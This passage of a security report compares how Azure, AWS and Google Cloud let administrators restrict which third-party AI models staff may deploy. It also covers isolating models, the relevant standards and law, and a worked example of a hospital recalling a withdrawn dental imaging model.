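On Azure, an administrator can list the publishers and exact model versions that developers may deploy through Foundry. Microsoft enforces the list with Azure Policy, its general tool for setting rules on cloud resources. The "Deny" setting blocks attempts to deploy anything else, while the "Audit" setting records violations without blocking them. A new rule takes at least 15 minutes to apply. Names must match exactly, including capital letters, so a typing mistake can block an approved model. The list also covers the model router, Microsoft's service for automatically choosing a model for each request.

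Ordinary job-based permissions are too blunt for this purpose. Microsoft concedes that they offer little help in blocking some models while allowing others.

Microsoft documents a separate policy, still labelled a preview, for the older Foundry portal. It covers both models that customers host on rented machines and those they use as a service. A company that uses both portals should test each by trying to deploy an unapproved model, as Microsoft recommends for the current portal. It should also check whether approving a publisher admits all of that publisher's models, because approving "Hugging Face", which Microsoft names as the creator of a whole collection, might let in thousands of models by strangers.

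Amazon's equivalent is the private hub, a smaller catalogue that an administrator fills with chosen models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker JumpStart now provides granular access control for foundation models* (2024) gives the example of a company that shows its staff only models under the Apache 2.0 licence. AWS's *Add models to a private hub* includes a short program that adds every public model in a category. An administrator who runs it without reviewing the results approves models that nobody has examined.

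Users can still reach the public hub after an administrator creates a private one. AWS's *Remove access to the SageMaker Public models hub* explains how to block it with a separate rule. The sample rule also blocks access to almost all Amazon S3 storage, so the administrator has to list any storage the private hub needs as exceptions.

AWS gives administrators less control over model versions than Azure does. When an administrator updates a private hub's link to a public model, they can change only the minimum version, according to AWS's *Update resources in a private hub*. Raising the minimum blocks an old version with a known problem but would not by itself block a bad new one.

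Google lets anyone with permission to use its AI platform deploy any model in Model Garden unless an administrator sets a policy. According to Google Cloud's *Control access to Model Garden models*, the policy lists the permitted models and actions, such as deploying or tuning. Administrators must enter each model separately, and a policy can hold at most 500 entries. A company that wants its staff to both deploy and tune every approved model can approve only 250, because each action needs its own entry.

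Each entry contains a publisher and a model name, but no version. If a stranger took over the name of an approved Hugging Face model, the approval would still apply unless Google's daily check detected in time that the original author had left. An administrator can also configure a project's own policy to override the company-wide one. The policy doesn't cover Model Registry, where customers keep models they have added themselves.

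None of these lists stops a developer from downloading a model directly in their own code. To prevent this, a company can block access to the hub except through its own cache, and approve models there. Unit 42 also advises searching the company's code for model names, including in default settings and comments.

### Limiting the damage when screening fails

A malicious model may pass every check, so companies also need to limit what it can reach. Containers on SageMaker have internet access by default, according to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026). If a customer turns on network isolation, the container can't make outgoing connections, even to Amazon's own storage, and gets no AWS credentials. SageMaker fetches the model's files separately, so the model can still run. AWS says models from JumpStart always run with network isolation.

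Withholding credentials matters as much as blocking network access, because in several of the attacks on managed platforms the researchers used credentials they found on the machine running their code.

Two of Amazon's standard containers can't use isolation because they need access to storage. A customer can instead put the model on a private network with chosen connections, but AWS warns that this takes more work and is easy to get wrong. Curry and Beanish's *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* recommends drawing a security perimeter around sensitive projects. The perimeter blocks transfers to outside services, including those attempted by someone who has broken into a machine inside it.

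Even if a compromised model runs in an isolated container, it can misuse anything available to an agent it controls. For example, an agent that summarises invoices needs to read only one folder. If it can read all 200 of the company's folders, the model can misuse all of them.

### Advice, standards and law

Most official guidance on third-party models is voluntary, even when the wording sounds compulsory. In the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), "shall" marks a requirement, but only for organisations that choose to follow the code. The code became the basis for a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't by itself oblige companies to comply, but a customer can require compliance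 in a contract.

The code and the standard have nearly identical rules on outside models. An organisation that follows them has to:

- assess the AI-specific risks of any external component
- justify in writing the use of a model that is poorly documented or secured
- run its own evaluations on a released model that it plans to use
- give the system only the permissions it needs
- keep an inventory, and a tested plan for recovery.

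These rules apply mainly to "developers", who create or adapt models, and "system operators", who deploy them. The UK government says a company that only sells or offers models is probably outside the code. A catalogue that only lists models could therefore be outside it too, but a managed AI platform that deploys them for customers would probably count as an operator.

A catalogue that quantises a model arguably adapts it, which would make the catalogue's operator a developer as well. ETSI's standard requires developers to publish hashes of the model components they pass on. If Microsoft or Google applied this rule to every converted file, customers could at least confirm that they all had the same file.

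In May 2025 CISA, the US cyber defence agency, announced joint advice with the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and foreign partners (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The advice is more about the data used to train and run AI systems than about choosing a finished model. The NSA also signed the March 2026 guide, but CISA did not.

The US standards agency, NIST, has applied its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* in December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). According to the legal site Inside Privacy, the draft treats supply chains as part of an organisation's governance and ranks its recommendations by priority. The ranking could help a company with limited staff decide what to do first.

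Several governments also want buyers to ask for lists of components. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out the minimum contents of such a list for AI systems, which supplements the usual software list. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* (2026) tells organisations that buy software, including AI and open-source software, to request a list. Individuals who publish models on a hub may never answer such a request.

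The March 2026 guide has the most practical advice on choosing models, but one suggestion is weak. The agencies say that compressing, pruning or fine-tuning a model before use can reduce some poisoning and hidden malware. These changes may well scramble a program hidden in the weights, but they are much less reliable against a learned backdoor, since backdoors have worked in quantised models and survived safety training. A company that makes them should verify the original model first and test the changed version afterwards.

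The guidance also covers recall only briefly. NCSC-NZ and its partners tell organisations to prepare an incident plan and make sure suppliers report problems when they discover them. ETSI's standard requires operators to tell users about security-relevant updates. Neither sets a deadline in hours or days, which is what a customer running a malicious model would most need.

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) contrasts the voluntary G7 list with parallel duties in the EU AI Act that will bind companies once they take effect. A company's duties depend partly on what it does with a model. According to ETSI, an organisation that deploys an AI system can be a "deployer" under the Act, and can also become a "provider" if it changes the system. The Act generally requires more of providers, so a company that plans to fine-tune a hub model should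 take legal advice first.

Cloud companies leave much of the security work to customers. For each security measure, Curry and Beanish separate what Google does from what customers should consider doing. Google encrypts stored data and logs administrators' actions, while customers have to set up approved lists, security perimeters and narrow permissions. The paper covers Google's own models and models that customers build or fine-tune, so it is of limited use for third-party models from a public hub.

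Google promises to protect customers of some AI services against certain legal claims, but the promise Curry and Beanish describe concerns intellectual property. A customer who wants help after deploying a malicious model should check whether the contract includes that help and a duty to warn.

### A hospital and a closed publisher

Suppose a hospital's dental clinic finds a model called toothfAIry in a cloud catalogue in June. DentalAI, the small company that published it, closed in March, and nobody looks after its Hugging Face account. If the company's web domain expires, a stranger could buy the domain, receive the account's password-reset emails and upload a new version of the model.

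| Who | What they have to check |
|---|---|
| The head of the clinic, as the model's owner | Whether a maintained alternative exists; how accurate the model is on the hospital's own images; how the clinic would work without it |
| Legal and purchasing staff | Whether the licence allows clinical use; who now owns DentalAI's rights; what medical device law and the cloud contract require |
| The security team | Which commit the files came from; whether anything changed after March; what scans and an isolated test run reveal |
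| The hospital's cloud staff | Whether the approved copy is the one running; whether it can reach the internet or patient records it doesn't need |
| The cloud provider | When it copied the model, from which commit, and whether it converted the files |

The date of DentalAI's closure is especially useful to the security team. Versions from before March date from when the company still controlled its account. The team needs an explanation for any later change, but there may be nobody left to provide one.

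If the provider can't name the commit, the hospital can download the last version from before March, run its own checks on it and use that version instead of the catalogue's copy.

The clinic should test the model on images whose diagnoses its dentists have already confirmed. The test could show that the model works badly with the hospital's X-ray machines, but it is unlikely to expose a hidden trigger. Under ETSI's standard, the hospital would probably also have to record why it chose a model that nobody can fix. If a maintained model is nearly as accurate, the hospital should choose it instead.

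Suppose the hospital goes ahead, and in October Hugging Face withdraws the model. The hospital's copy keeps working. The hospital can't count on a warning from its cloud provider, so it will learn of the withdrawal promptly only if it has set up an automatic check of the model's page. It then has to act in roughly this order:

1. The head of the clinic takes the model out of use, and the dentists go back to reading images without it. Cloud staff shut down the endpoint and remove the model from the approved list. On Azure, changing the list alone would block new deployments but leave the existing endpoint running.
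2. The security team seals one copy of the model and its logs for investigators. It deletes the others, including cached, converted and fine-tuned versions.
3. The team asks Hugging Face why it withdrew the model and which commits are affected. The reason could be malware, a copyright complaint or the removal of an abandoned account.
4. If the hospital's version contained malicious code, the team replaces every password and key that the code could have read. If the problem lies in the model's answers, dentists have to recheck patients. At 40 images a day for 80 working days, that means 3,200 images.
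5. The head of the clinic decides whether to bring the model back or retire it. If the withdrawal had nothing to do with security and the licence still allows clinical use, the clinic can start using it again.

Steps 2 and 4 depend on records that the hospital began keeping in June. Google Cloud's inventory tool, for example, keeps at most 35 days of change history, so in October it couldn't show where staff had deployed the model four months earlier.

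If the hospital had fetched the model by reference and kept no copy of its own, the endpoint might fail at its next restart. The hospital might then notice sooner that the model had been withdrawn, but it would have no files to investigate.

### The dispute over strict approval lists

Supporters of strict lists point out that a company can properly test and monitor 20 models but not 2,000. A short list also makes it faster to recall a compromised model, because staff know what they are looking for. And an employee who wants to try this week's most popular model, which may be a fake, has to wait until others have had time to examine it.

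Critics reply that approving models slowly also creates risks. Staff may keep using an old version with a known flaw because nobody has approved the new one. An employee with a deadline may download a model onto a personal laptop, where the company can't scan, monitor or recall it. Google's requirement to enter models one at a time adds to the delay.

There is little solid evidence on how often staff get round these lists. NCSC-NZ and its partners cite a survey in which most organisations reported AI-related data leaks, but it did not measure how companies approve models. Nguyen and colleagues' study of public code doesn't show what companies' networks block or scan either. A company can get better evidence about its own staff by comparing the Hugging Face downloads in its network logs with its approved list.

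A company can avoid much of the disagreement by fully reviewing only the models it will use for real work. Staff could try other models without waiting for permission in a sandbox, a separate environment with no outgoing connections, passwords or confidential data. Suppose they ask for 60 models a year and a full review takes three working days. Reviewing all 60 would take 180 days, most of one person's working year. If only ten turn out to be worth using, reviewing those would take 30 days.

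This works only if the sandbox stays separate. If staff paste customer records into it because the approved model is worse, the company is using an unreviewed model for real work.
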